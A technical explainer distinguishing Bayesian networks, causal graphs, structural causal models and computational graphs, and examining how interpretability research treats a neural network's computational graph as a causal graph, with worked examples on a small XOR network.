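# Directed acyclic graphs, causal graphs and the mechanisms extracted from neural networks

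## Four kinds of graph and what their arrows mean

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a set of nodes joined by arrows, in which no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. Statisticians use DAGs to record which quantities are independent of which. Epidemiologists and economists use them to record what causes what, and programmers use them to track which values a calculation needs before it can produce the next one. The calculation in a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, can also be drawn as a DAG, because each of the network's internal numbers depends on earlier ones. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs, extract smaller DAGs from this large one. They call each smaller DAG a circuit, or more loosely a mechanism, and claim that it produces a particular behaviour.

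Theorems about causal graphs carry over to neural networks if all of these graphs are the same object, but will mislead if the graphs only look alike. A DAG by itself has no meaning beyond the order its arrows impose. Four kinds of graph each add a different meaning: the Bayesian network, the causal graph, the graph of a structural causal model and the computational graph.

These graphs all share some vocabulary. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. A node's descendants are the nodes reachable from it by following arrows forwards. A path is a sequence of nodes, each joined to the next by an arrow in either direction. Because a DAG has no cycles, one can always list its nodes so that every arrow runs from an earlier node to a later one.

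### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a DAG whose nodes are random variables, together with a probability distribution that splits into a product along the graph. *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Interventional Distributions in Latent Variable Causal Models* (2012) gives the condition in its usual form:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | pa(vᵢ))

Here pa(vᵢ) stands for the values of the parents of vᵢ. Statisticians call this product the factorisation of the distribution over the graph.

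The formula restricts a distribution only through the arrows missing from the graph. For three variables, the rules of probability guarantee P(a, b, c) = P(a) P(b | a) P(c | a, b) for any distribution. This is the factorisation of a graph with all three arrows A → B, A → C and B → C, so that graph rules nothing out. If A → C is removed, the last factor becomes P(c | b), which means that learning A adds nothing about C for anyone who already knows B. Such restrictions also reduce how many numbers must be stored. A full table of probabilities for ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,023 numbers, while a Bayesian network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 80.

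One can find the independences by algebra or read them from the graph with a rule called d-separation. The rule is based on how the middle node of three connected nodes affects the dependence between the other two.

- In a chain, A → B → C, the ends are normally dependent, and they become independent once one conditions on B, that is, looks only at cases with the same value of B. Rain wets the road and a wet road lengthens braking distances. Among equally wet roads, the rain makes no further difference.
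- A fork, A ← B → C, behaves the same way. A storm front pushes the barometer down and brings rain, so the two go together until one compares only days with the same front.
- A collider, A → B ← C, does the reverse. Toss two fair coins, A and C, and let B record whether they differ. The coins are independent. But anyone who knows that they differ, and sees heads on the first, knows that the second shows tails.

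The collider, a → b ← c, surprises people most. Its joint distribution is P(a, b, c) = P(a) P(c) P(b | a, c). Summing over b leaves P(a) P(c), so a and c are independent. Conditioning on b keeps the factor P(b | a, c), which generally makes a and c dependent.

*Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) gives a compact rule for longer paths. A path is active given a set of variables Z if no non-collider on it belongs to Z, and if every collider on it either belongs to Z or has a descendant that does. Two sets of variables are d-separated given Z when no active path connects them. Descendants matter because a consequence of a collider carries information about the collider. For example, a lamp that lights up when the coins differ tells an observer as much about them as B does.

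*Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) includes the theorem that a distribution factorises over a DAG exactly when every d-separation in the graph is a conditional independence in the distribution. Inferring a d-separation from an observed independence requires a further assumption, called faithfulness.

The chain A → B → C, its reversal A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C all imply the same single independence, that of A and C given B. DAGs that imply exactly the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Two DAGs are equivalent when they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them. Equivalent graphs fit exactly the same distributions, so the direction of an arrow in a Bayesian network is often arbitrary. No amount of passive observation can distinguish equivalent graphs without added assumptions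 about the shape of the functions or the noise.

### Causal graphs

The smallest pair of equivalent graphs is A → B and B → A. Suppose A and B are yes-or-no variables, and a survey finds both present in 40% of cases, only A in 10%, only B in 20% and neither in 30%. The graph A → B represents these results as P(A) times P(B | A). A is present half the time, and B is present with probability 0.8 when A is present and 0.4 when A is absent. The graph B → A represents them as P(B) times P(A | B). B is present 60% of the time, and A is present with probability 2/3 when B is present and 1/4 when B is absent. Both products give the same four percentages, so both graphs are valid Bayesian networks for the survey.

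A causal graph is a DAG whose arrows show which variables respond directly when somebody sets another variable from outside. Setting a variable this way is called an intervention. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work introduced most of this vocabulary, writes it do(A = 1) to distinguish it from observing that A is 1. In the graph, an intervention removes every arrow into the variable being set and leaves the other arrows in place. *Causality, mediation and time* uses Pearl's term for this, surgery, and explains its purpose with a confounder, a variable that influences both an exposure and its outcome. Surgery stops the confounder from influencing the exposure, so what remains is the exposure's own influence on the outcome.

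In the formula, the cut deletes one factor. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) calls the result the truncated factorisation:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(vⱼ)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | pa(vᵢ)), over all i except j

with vⱼ held at its chosen value wherever it appears among the parents of something else. Apply this to the survey, and the two graphs part company.

| Quantity | If A → B | If B → A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of B among cases where A is present | 0.8 | 0.8 |
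| Chance of A among cases where B is present | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance of B after somebody sets A to 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of A after somebody sets B to 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |

The graphs agree on the first two rows, which come from observation. The last two rows concern interventions, and under each graph one of the variables stays at its ordinary rate. A hidden common cause of A and B would also fit the survey, and would give 0.6 and 0.5 in the last two rows because neither variable would affect the other.

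So the extra content of a causal graph has to come from somewhere other than the distribution. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system*, an ecological study, explains that finding a correlation takes only enough observations, while predicting the effect of an intervention takes either an experiment or a causal model that somebody is prepared to defend. The standard of success is also stricter. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) reserves the name "true causal DAG" for a graph that gives the right answer under every possible intervention, so a single wrong answer rules a graph out, and no finite number of right answers quite establishes that it is the true one.

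On this definition, A causes B if and only if some possible intervention on A would change B, or the probabilities of B's values. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* accepts the objection that the definition is circular, since an intervention is itself a kind of causing, but counts this as an advance. The definition has testable consequences, and nobody has to reduce causation to something else before using it.

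The word "directly" is relative to the variables in the graph. If we add a variable M between A and B, the single arrow A → B may become A → M → B, even though nothing in the world has changed. This will matter for neural networks, where we can choose the variables more or less at will.

People confuse Bayesian networks with causal graphs partly because some authors use one graph as both. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* explicitly uses its DAGs to represent both direct causal relationships and the factorisation of the joint distribution. This convention is legitimate, but the survey shows that a DAG can factorise the joint distribution correctly even when its arrows don't represent direct causal relationships.

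### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

A causal graph leaves out the functions. From A → B one learns that B responds to A, but not how. A structural causal model, or SCM, supplies the missing part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind paper on language models that compensate for damage to their own layers, define an SCM by its four ingredients:

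- exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model;
- endogenous variables V, whose values the model computes;
- one deterministic function for each endogenous variable, vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ);
- a probability distribution P(u) over the exogenous variables.

All the randomness enters through U, and the value of U determines every other variable. The functions also determine the graph, which has an arrow to each variable from every argument of its function. Causal modellers call each function a mechanism. The word is broader in interpretability, where a mechanism contains more than any graph.

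Many texts give each endogenous variable its own noise term and write vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ). *Causal Structure Learning* points out that when the noise terms are independent of one another, the distribution factorises over the graph, so the SCM's graph is also a Bayesian network. When two noise terms share a source, such as an unmeasured common cause, the factorisation over the remaining variables can fail even though every function is correct.

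An intervention on an SCM replaces one variable's function with a constant. McGrath and colleagues write Y(u | do(Z = z′)) for the value that Y then takes when the outside conditions are u. A causal graph cannot provide u, even with probabilities attached. The value of u picks out a single case, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a single case, given what did happen, if something had been different.

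Here are two SCMs for the survey, both with the graph A → B. In each, U is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of A. When A = 0, both models set B to 1 if U is below 0.4. When A = 1, the first sets B to 1 if U is below 0.8, and the second does so if U is above 0.2. In both models, B = 1 with probability 0.4 when A = 0 and 0.8 when A = 1, so they both reproduce the survey and give the same predictions for every intervention on A or B.

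Suppose we observe A = 0 and B = 1 and want to know what B would have been with A = 1. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes the method, which is to infer the exogenous values from the observations and then apply the intervention. In both models, the observations imply that U is below 0.4. If we set A to 1 and leave U unchanged, B is certain to be 1 in the first model. In the second, B = 1 only if U is above 0.2, which is true of half the values below 0.4, so the probability is 0.5. The counterfactuals differ even though the graph and all the interventional probabilities are identical. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* likewise notes that causal DAGs do not directly represent counterfactual outcomes.

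In symbols, with B′ for the value B would take with A set to 1, the questions are these:

- Observing: P(B = 1 | A = 1), which is 0.8 on any model that fits the survey.
- Intervening: P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)), which is 0.8 if A → B and 0.6 if B → A.
- Asking a counterfactual: P(B′ = 1 | A = 0, B = 1), which is 1 or 0.5 depending on the functions.

### Computational graphs and the parts of a network

In a computational graph, an arrow from one value to another means that the program uses the first to calculate the second. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) illustrates this with the expression L = c(a + 2b). The program computes d = 2b, then e = a + d, then L = c·e, so arrows run from b to d, from a and d to e, and from c and e to L. If a = 3, b = 1 and c = −2, then d = 2, e = 5 and L = −10. Machine-learning software keeps these graphs so that it can work backwards through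 them to find how the final result changes with each input. Training a network consists largely of repeating this calculation.

This graph involves no probability, and anyone can check it by reading the program, without running an experiment. An arrow from d to e is correct if the program uses d to compute e, even if that computation multiplies d by zero. The same program can also be drawn at different scales. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, the sixth chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, notes that there are many ways to formalise a computation as a graph, and draws the same network twice, once with a node for every unit and once with a node for every layer.

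A unit is the smallest part of a neural network. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer is a row of units that work in parallel on the outputs of earlier rows, and "activation" also means the list of values a layer produces. A hidden layer lies between the input and the output. In a feedforward network, no output returns to an earlier layer, so the graph has no cycles. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

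Most current language models are transformers, a feedforward design with two extra features that matter here. A transformer receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each token's position it maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite the stream. They add to it. McGrath and colleagues write the stream at a given position after layer l as

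z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of attention and m(l) that of an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, a small feedforward network that handles each position separately. Attention moves information between positions: it takes a weighted mixture of values from the current and earlier positions, and computes the weights from the streams themselves. An attention layer usually has several heads, each with a mixture of its own. At the end, the model turns the last stream into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, a late layer can draw on the output of any earlier one. A transformer's graph therefore has many more arrows than a plain stack of layers, with routes that skip most of the network.

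### A network small enough to compute by hand

Nobody can check a transformer with pencil and paper. *Deep Feedforward Networks* contains a network that one can check. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
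| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two inputs, which is 1 only when exactly one input is 1. The unit h1 equals the number of inputs that are 1, and h2 is 1 only when both are. The output equals h1, except that when both inputs are 1, 2 is subtracted to give 0.

XOR is a standard example because a network without a hidden layer cannot compute it. The output has to rise with x2 when x1 is 0 and fall with x2 when x1 is 1, but a linear formula has only one coefficient for x2. The linear formula with the lowest squared error outputs 0.5 for every input. The hidden layer solves this problem by mapping both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so the hidden values contain no information about which of the two inputs was on.

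The example is artificial in that its weights were written by hand. The textbook warns that training would not usually find such clean whole numbers, and that other solutions compute XOR just as well. Jurafsky and Martin use the same weights but also apply ReLU to the output. This doesn't change the result for any of the four inputs, and can matter only if someone sets the hidden units to values that no input produces. With h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, for example, the textbook's version gives y = −2 and Jurafsky and Martin's gives 0.

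The network's graph has five nodes and six arrows, from each input to each hidden unit and from each hidden unit to y. In a Bayesian network, the arrow from h1 to y would allow y to depend on h1 even among cases with the same h2. In a causal graph, it would mean that y responds when someone sets h1 and holds h2 fixed. In an SCM, it means that h1 appears in the function for y, and in a computational graph, that the program uses h1 to calculate y. Interpretability researchers mostly move straight from the computational reading to the causal one, though each of the four readings can be wrong in a different way. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes a line of work going back to 2020 that treats a network's computational graph as a causal graph.

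| Graph | What a node is | What an arrow means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG alone | Anything | That one node comes before another | Nothing in the world; a cycle only means that the drawing is not a DAG |
| Bayesian network | A random variable | That the child may depend on the parent; the missing arrows imply independences | A dependence between variables that the graph d-separates |
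| Causal graph | A variable that somebody could set | That the child responds directly when somebody sets the parent | An intervention with a result that the graph rules out, such as a change in a variable with no route to it from the one set |
| Graph of a structural causal model | An outside input, or a variable with a function of its own | That the parent is an argument of the child's function | A case in which the real system, under the same inputs and intervention, takes values that the functions do not give |
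| Computational graph | A value in a program, or the operation that produces it | That the program uses the parent to calculate the child | The program itself, if it calculates the child without the parent or uses a value that the graph leaves out |

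## Treating a network's computational graph as a causal graph

A program containing the line e = a + d uses d to calculate e, but concluding that changing d would change e takes a further step. McGrath and colleagues draw this conclusion in a section heading, "the compute graph is the causal graph", and justify it by matching the parts of a network to the parts of a structural causal model (SCM). The input data correspond to the exogenous variables, the activations and outputs to the endogenous variables, and the network's arithmetic to the functions. To intervene, one overwrites an activation during a forward pass and lets the program calculate everything downstream using the new value.

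In the XOR network, x1 and x2 are exogenous, h1, h2 and y are endogenous, and the three formulas are the functions. An SCM also needs a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which no network contains. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a small feedforward network the same way and draws the input from an evaluation distribution, meaning whatever inputs the researcher chooses to test. Here we might make the four inputs equally likely. On the input (1, 1), the network computes h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and y = 0. If we overwrite h2 with 0, y becomes 2.

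This works because the network computes y only from the stored values of h1 and h2. An overwritten h2 therefore affects y exactly as a naturally computed h2 with the same value would. Overwriting h2 also leaves the formulas for h1 and y unchanged, a condition that holds by construction in a program but is an assumption outside computers. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure may also alter how the body regulates it, and then the old equations no longer apply.

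A network's computational graph is a causal graph only of the network's own workings. McGrath and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason about causes.

### Reading the arrows off the functions

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model without mentioning a graph. Their model has a set of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a function for each variable that formally takes the values of all the variables. The arrows come afterwards. Y is a parent of X if there are some setting z of the other variables and two values y and y′ of Y such that

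F(z, y) ≠ F(z, y′)

where F is the function for X. In words, changing Y alone must be able to change X in at least one setting of everything else.

In the XOR network, x1 is a parent of h2 because changing x1 changes h2 for at least one value of x2. When x2 is 1, raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises h2 from 0 to 1, although h2 stays at 0 whenever x2 is 0. The network's other five arrows also pass this test.

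Under this definition, the causal graph can differ slightly from the computational graph, since it can have fewer arrows, though never more. For example, if a program multiplies d by zero to get e, the arrow from d to e belongs to the computational graph but not to the causal graph. McGrath and colleagues' slogan is exact only once such arrows are removed.

The arrows also depend on which input values we allow. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2). If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, h3 is always 0, so it has no parents, but if they can be any numbers, x1 and x2 are both parents of h3.

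The test is easy to pass, so we learn little from an arrow. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, points out that intervening on individual neurons reveals causal links to all the neurons downstream, which just reproduces the network's architecture. An arrow doesn't show that the parent matters for the particular input being processed, or that its influence reaches the output.

The first variable in a causal chain can have no effect on the last, even when each variable depends on the one before it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. The same thing happens in the XOR network if we connect both inputs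 to a single switch t. When t = 0, h1, h2 and y are all 0. When t = 1, h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, but y is still 0. The switch therefore has no effect on y, even though it changes both hidden units and y depends on each of them.

### Nothing is hidden except the meaning

Causal research is usually hard because the researcher can't see the functions, can't measure some of the variables and can't carry out most of the interventions. McGrath and colleagues describe neural networks as almost the opposite case. Researchers know the causal model with certainty, down to the individual parameters, can read every variable at once, and can run long series of interventions quickly.

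The survey of A and B did not determine the graph or the functions, and we had to infer U from the observations. For a network, we know the graph and the functions, and the exogenous values are the recorded input. To find what y would have been on this input if h2 had been 0, we run the input again with h2 set to 0. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes that the result for a fixed input and a fixed intervention is a vector of values, not a distribution. Randomness enters only when the researcher samples the inputs or the interventions.

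Geiger and colleagues conclude that experiments can test claims about a network's structure very strictly, because we can measure and set its variables exactly. Nobody can do this with weather, brains or economies, which also consist of many small interacting variables.

They also concede that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model, and that these facts don't make the model intelligible. An interpretability researcher starts with all the causal arrows and looks for variables that mean something, whereas an epidemiologist starts with meaningful variables, such as smoking and income, and looks for the arrows between them. The identity between the computational graph and the causal graph doesn't help find meaningful variables, because it applies to whatever variables one has already chosen.

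### One network, many causal graphs

Let us add a node s = x1 + x2 to the XOR network. Its equations become:

s = x1 + x2

h1 = ReLU(s)

h2 = ReLU(s − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

For every input, h1, h2 and y have the same values as before, but x1 and x2 are now parents of s rather than of h1 and h2, and s is the parent of both hidden units. We can also remove a node by substituting its formula into its children's formulas, or merge h1 and h2 into a single node whose value is a pair of numbers.

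| Values named between the inputs and y | Number of arrows | Parents of h1 | Parents of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 6 | x1 and x2 | h1 and h2 |
| s, h1 and h2 | 6 | s | h1 and h2 |
| h2 only | 5 | h1 is not a node | x1, x2 and h2 |
| The pair H = (h1, h2) | 3 | h1 is not a node | H |
| None | 2 | h1 is not a node | x1 and x2 |

All five graphs are correct, because each predicts the result of every intervention on its own nodes. The choice of variables sets a graph's level of detail and determines which interventions it can describe. For example, the graph with only x1, x2 and y cannot describe overwriting h2. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that, at this extreme, any black box counts as a causal model, since one can always write a single variable v = h(input), where h is the whole box.

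The node s also shows that a variable's values are not enough to identify it. The sum x1 + x2 is never negative, so s and h1 are equal on all four inputs, and someone could tell them apart only by intervening, not by recording activations. On the input (1, 1), setting s to 1 gives h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and y = 1, while setting h1 to 1 leaves h2 at 1 and gives y = −1.

Some drawing conventions require extra nodes. *Computational Graph Completion* (Owhadi, 2021) puts variables on the nodes and functions on the arrows, and an ordinary node with several incoming arrows sums their outputs. This works for y = h1 − 2·h2, but not for h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), which cannot be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2 if the inputs can be negative. The graph therefore needs either s or a node that collects x1 and x2 into a pair. Unlike traditional computational graphs, the convention also permits cycles,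 which makes it a poor guide to the order of a calculation.

### Neurons, directions, heads and positions

In a real network, the possible nodes are much more varied. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives every neuron in a layer its own node. McGrath and colleagues experiment on whole layers because they consider the correct unit of analysis unsettled, though they acknowledge that layers are probably too coarse. Attention heads fall between neurons and layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use the word "feature" for single neurons, directions in the space of activations, entries in a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to re-describe the activations), and the nodes of circuits. One can intervene on all of these. The paper attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

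Neurons look like the natural choice, since the program stores a number for each. The trouble is that many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. A direction combines several neurons in fixed proportions, and switching from neurons to directions can change the arrows. In the XOR network, let

a = h1 − 2·h2 and b = h2

These two numbers contain the same information as h1 and h2, since h1 = a + 2b. But the output is now y = a, so b has no arrow to y. The output depends on both hidden nodes when the nodes are neurons, but on only one when they are directions.

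Intervening on b is more complicated than intervening on a neuron. To raise b by 1 and hold a fixed, we have to raise h2 by 1 and h1 by 2. Geiger and colleagues note that ordinary interventions replace a variable's function entirely, so they can't isolate a quantity that shares its neurons with other quantities. They solve this by translating the activations into new coordinates, setting one coordinate, and translating back.

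Even whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the choice of variables. Bleher studies small networks that classify points in the plane by quadrant, and takes the signs of the two coordinates as the relevant features. With these features, a neuron that computes ReLU(x) responds to one feature, while a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y) mixes two. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees and use the signs of the new coordinates, the first neuron mixes two features and the second responds to one.

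Bleher's main objection to neuron graphs is that they connect neurons only in pairs. Suppressing a group of neurons together can affect another neuron in a way that suppressing them one at a time doesn't reveal. The SCM captures this effect because its functions take all the parents at once, but the graph's arrows don't show it. Bleher adds links from groups of neurons to single targets. The number of pairs of non-overlapping groups grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of neurons, so testing them all is impractical. The method instead builds larger groups only from smaller ones that have already passed.

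In a transformer, one component at two token positions can be treated as one variable or two. *Look Before You Leap* gives the residual stream a separate node for every layer and every position. The arrows then show, as a graph of layers would not, that attention passes information only from earlier positions to later ones, so an activation at position 7 can never be a parent of one at position 3. But the model no longer has a single graph. A prompt with twice as many tokens has a graph with twice as many columns, and the tenth token may be a name in one prompt and a comma in another. This is one reason why, according to *Look Before You Leap*, experiments on such graphs need datasets with precise control over individual tokens.

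The arrows in the graph also depend on the architecture. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP reads the residual stream after the layer's attention has added its output, so there is an arrow from the attention output to the MLP output. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP both read the stream as it was after the previous layer, so there is no such arrow.

### Two ways to draw the residual stream

In the update rule z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l), the stream z(l) appears as a value that the program computes, and one can give it a node at every layer. But one can also add up the updates over all L layers:

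z(L) = z(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where z(0) is the starting value, which encodes the token and its position. Now the intermediate streams have vanished, and each component's output goes straight into the final sum. McGrath and colleagues call this the unrolled view. The same substitution works for the input of every component in between, so each component receives an arrow from z(0) and from all the components in earlier layers.

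In a 32-layer model where each layer's attention and MLP both read the previous layer's residual stream, the graph for a single token position has 161 arrows if each stream is a node: five per layer and one to the logits. Without the stream nodes, it has 2,113.

The two graphs are equally accurate, but they make different experiments easy to describe. In the graph with stream nodes, everything that layer 3 contributes to layer 9 passes through every node from z(3) to z(8), so overwriting z(5) erases the contributions of all earlier layers together. In the unrolled graph, layer 3's attention has its own arrow to layer 9's attention, and one can change what travels along that arrow without changing the rest. Whether layer 3 affects layer 9 "directly" therefore depends on which graph is used.

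Mueller sees the choice of nodes as a trade-off between how easy they are to interpret and how reliably dependence carries along a chain of them. Mueller suggests that dependence would carry along the chain from A through B to C if B were the entire residual vector, because B would then be a bottleneck that every route from A to C passes through. Individual neurons, heads and features are easier to interpret than a whole residual vector, but they are rarely bottlenecks, so chains through them are less reliable.

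However, a bottleneck is not quite enough to guarantee the result. Mueller's condition, which comes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, also requires that A can set B to every value B can take. In the XOR network with a single switch t, the pair H = (h1, h2) is a bottleneck between t and y. H depends on t, and y depends on H, since H = (1, 0) would give y = 1. But t can only produce (0, 0) and (2, 1), which both give y = 0. A chain through the residual stream may fail for the same reason, because a single upstream neuron can't set a vector with thousands of entries to every possible value.

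### Messages that travel along the arrows

All the graphs so far have had variables as nodes. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) use computing units as nodes instead. They wrote mainly for neuroscientists, and a node in their graphs might be a neuron or a brain region. At each time step, a node receives messages on its incoming edges, computes a function of them, and sends results on its outgoing edges, possibly a different one on each. The messages are the random variables, so the random variables belong to the edges rather than being the nodes, as the paper points out they are in a Bayesian network.

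Tracking information about a variable M through a system by observation alone, without interventions, requires more than testing whether each edge's message is statistically dependent on M. For example, let M and Z be independent fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. Node A receives both and sends M XOR Z to node B, while node C sends Z to B. B takes the XOR of the two messages and recovers M. Each message on its own is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever M is, so the test detects information about M at A and at B, but on neither of the edges into B.

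Venkatesh and colleagues rule out such definitions with what they call the Broken Telephone property: if no edge carries information about M at one time, none may carry it later. Checking each edge together with one other edge doesn't solve the problem, because the sender can use two noise coins. Checking each edge given all the others fails when another edge carries a duplicate, since the duplicate leaves nothing for the edge to add. The definition they adopt says that edge E carries information about M if, for some set S of other edges at the same time,

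I(M; X(E) | X(S)) > 0

Here X(E) is the message on E and X(S) the messages on S. The left side is the conditional mutual information, which is positive exactly when M and X(E) are dependent given X(S).

Under this definition, the edge from C to B carries information about M, because someone who has seen M XOR Z can use Z to work out M. But Z is a coin toss, so changing M would not change it. An edge can therefore carry information about M without carrying an effect of M, so a map of information flow is not a causal graph, even when both have the same nodes and edges. Venkatesh and colleagues expect that finding which messages influenced a given node's output will require some formal treatment of causality.

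In an ordinary feedforward network, we can easily convert a graph with messages on its edges into one with messages on its nodes, because each unit computes one number and every unit in the next layer reads that same number. The distinction matters when a researcher changes what one component receives from another but not what the other recipients receive. The researcher is then treating the sender as if it could send different messages along different edges, which it never does in the original program.

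### Loops, generated text and weights

A recurrent network feeds some of its outputs back as inputs at the next step, so a graph with one node per unit has a cycle. We can make the XOR network recurrent by feeding y back as x1 and supplying a new bit as x2 at each step. It then tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Starting from y = 0 and given the bits 1, 0 and 1, it outputs 1, 1 and 0.

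To remove the cycle, we give each variable a separate node for every time step. The three steps of this example take three copies of the XOR network, with 18 arrows in total, and the output of each copy is an input of the next. Venkatesh and colleagues do the same for any system of communicating nodes. In their graph, every edge runs from a node at time t to a node at time t + 1, and a node's memory becomes an edge to its own later copy. This unrolling also makes interventions precise. In the graph with a cycle, "set y to 0" could mean once or at every step. In the unrolled graph, we can set only the first output to 0, and the outputs become 0, 0 and 1.

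Text generation unrolls in the same way. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, other software picks a token, and the model runs again on the longer text. The arrows run from the prompt to the logits, from the logits to the new token, and from that token to activations at its own and later positions. No arrow returns to an earlier position, so the graph is acyclic. A generated token is endogenous in this graph but exogenous in a graph of the next forward pass alone.

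If the software always picks the most probable token, generation is deterministic. Usually it samples, and the graph must include that randomness. McGrath and colleagues suggest extra exogenous nodes for networks with internal noise, and the same method works for sampling, with one random number u for each token. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the sampler picks "yes" when u is below 0.7. With u = 0.6, the answer is "yes". If an intervention on an activation lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.5, the same u gives "no". Another sampler might pick "yes" when u is above 0.3 before the intervention and above 0.5 after it, which would give "yes" both times. The two samplers have the same probabilities but can give different answers for the same u, so a counterfactual about generated text depends on the sampler's code as well as the network.

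Weights are not usually nodes in these graphs. In Bleher's mapping, which is typical, the weights, biases and non-linear functions together determine the functions of the SCM, and only inputs and activations are variables. The XOR network has nine parameters, counting a zero bias on the output, and they are the same for all four inputs. Making them nodes would add nine constants to a graph of five variables. In the unrolled recurrent network, each parameter would also need arrows into all three copies.

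One can still intervene on a weight, but this differs from overwriting an activation. Setting h2 to 0 affects one run, and every unit that takes h2 as input receives the 0. Changing the weight of −2 on the connection from h2 to y affects only that connection, but it affects every later run until somebody changes it back. Geiger and colleagues would class it as a soft intervention, which gives a variable a new function of its parents instead of a constant value. If the question is how training produced the network, the weights do vary, so they belong in the graph as nodes. Attention weights, despite their name, are already nodes because they are activations, which a transformer computes afresh from each input.

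## Why the arrows do not match the statistics of activations

The causal graph of the XOR network needs an arrow from h2 to y, because overwriting h2 changes y. But someone who only recorded the network's activations, without overwriting any, would find a reason to delete that arrow. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent fair coin tosses, and a researcher runs the network many times and writes down h1, h2 and y. Only three combinations occur:

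| h1 | h2 | y | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

Each row has a different value of h1, so h1 determines both h2 and y. This makes y independent of h2 given h1. The graph does not imply this independence, because an arrow joins h2 and y, and no conditioning set can d-separate two nodes joined by an arrow.

### The faithfulness condition

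Under the Markov condition, every d-separation in a DAG corresponds to an independence in the distribution over its variables. Faithfulness is the converse, that every independence in the distribution corresponds to a d-separation in the graph. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) notes that an SCM satisfies the Markov condition by construction, while faithfulness is an assumption that can fail.

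In *On the Logic of Causal Models*, a 1988 conference paper put online in 2013, Geiger and Pearl call a DAG that meets both conditions a perfect map. They prove that every DAG is a perfect map of some distribution. Many distributions have no perfect map, however, and for those they settle for a graph that shows only true independences and omits as few of them as possible.

The XOR network's graph satisfies the Markov condition as long as the two inputs are independent. The tokens of a prompt are not independent, but a transformer's graph still satisfies the condition if we treat the whole prompt as a single exogenous variable. A network's graph is then a valid Bayesian network for its activations. Every independence it implies holds, but many others hold that it does not imply. For example, every activation in a forward pass is constant given the whole prompt, so any two activations are conditionally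 independent, even if an arrow joins them.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists cancelling paths, XOR-type links and deterministic relations among the causes of such failures. All three occur in the XOR network.

In an example from *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023), X affects Z directly with strength c and also through Y, with strengths a and b. The two routes cancel only if ab + c is exactly 0, and then a graph without the direct arrow fits the data equally well. In the same way, a single switch connected to both inputs of the XOR network has no effect on y, because it adds 2 through h1 and subtracts 2 through h2.

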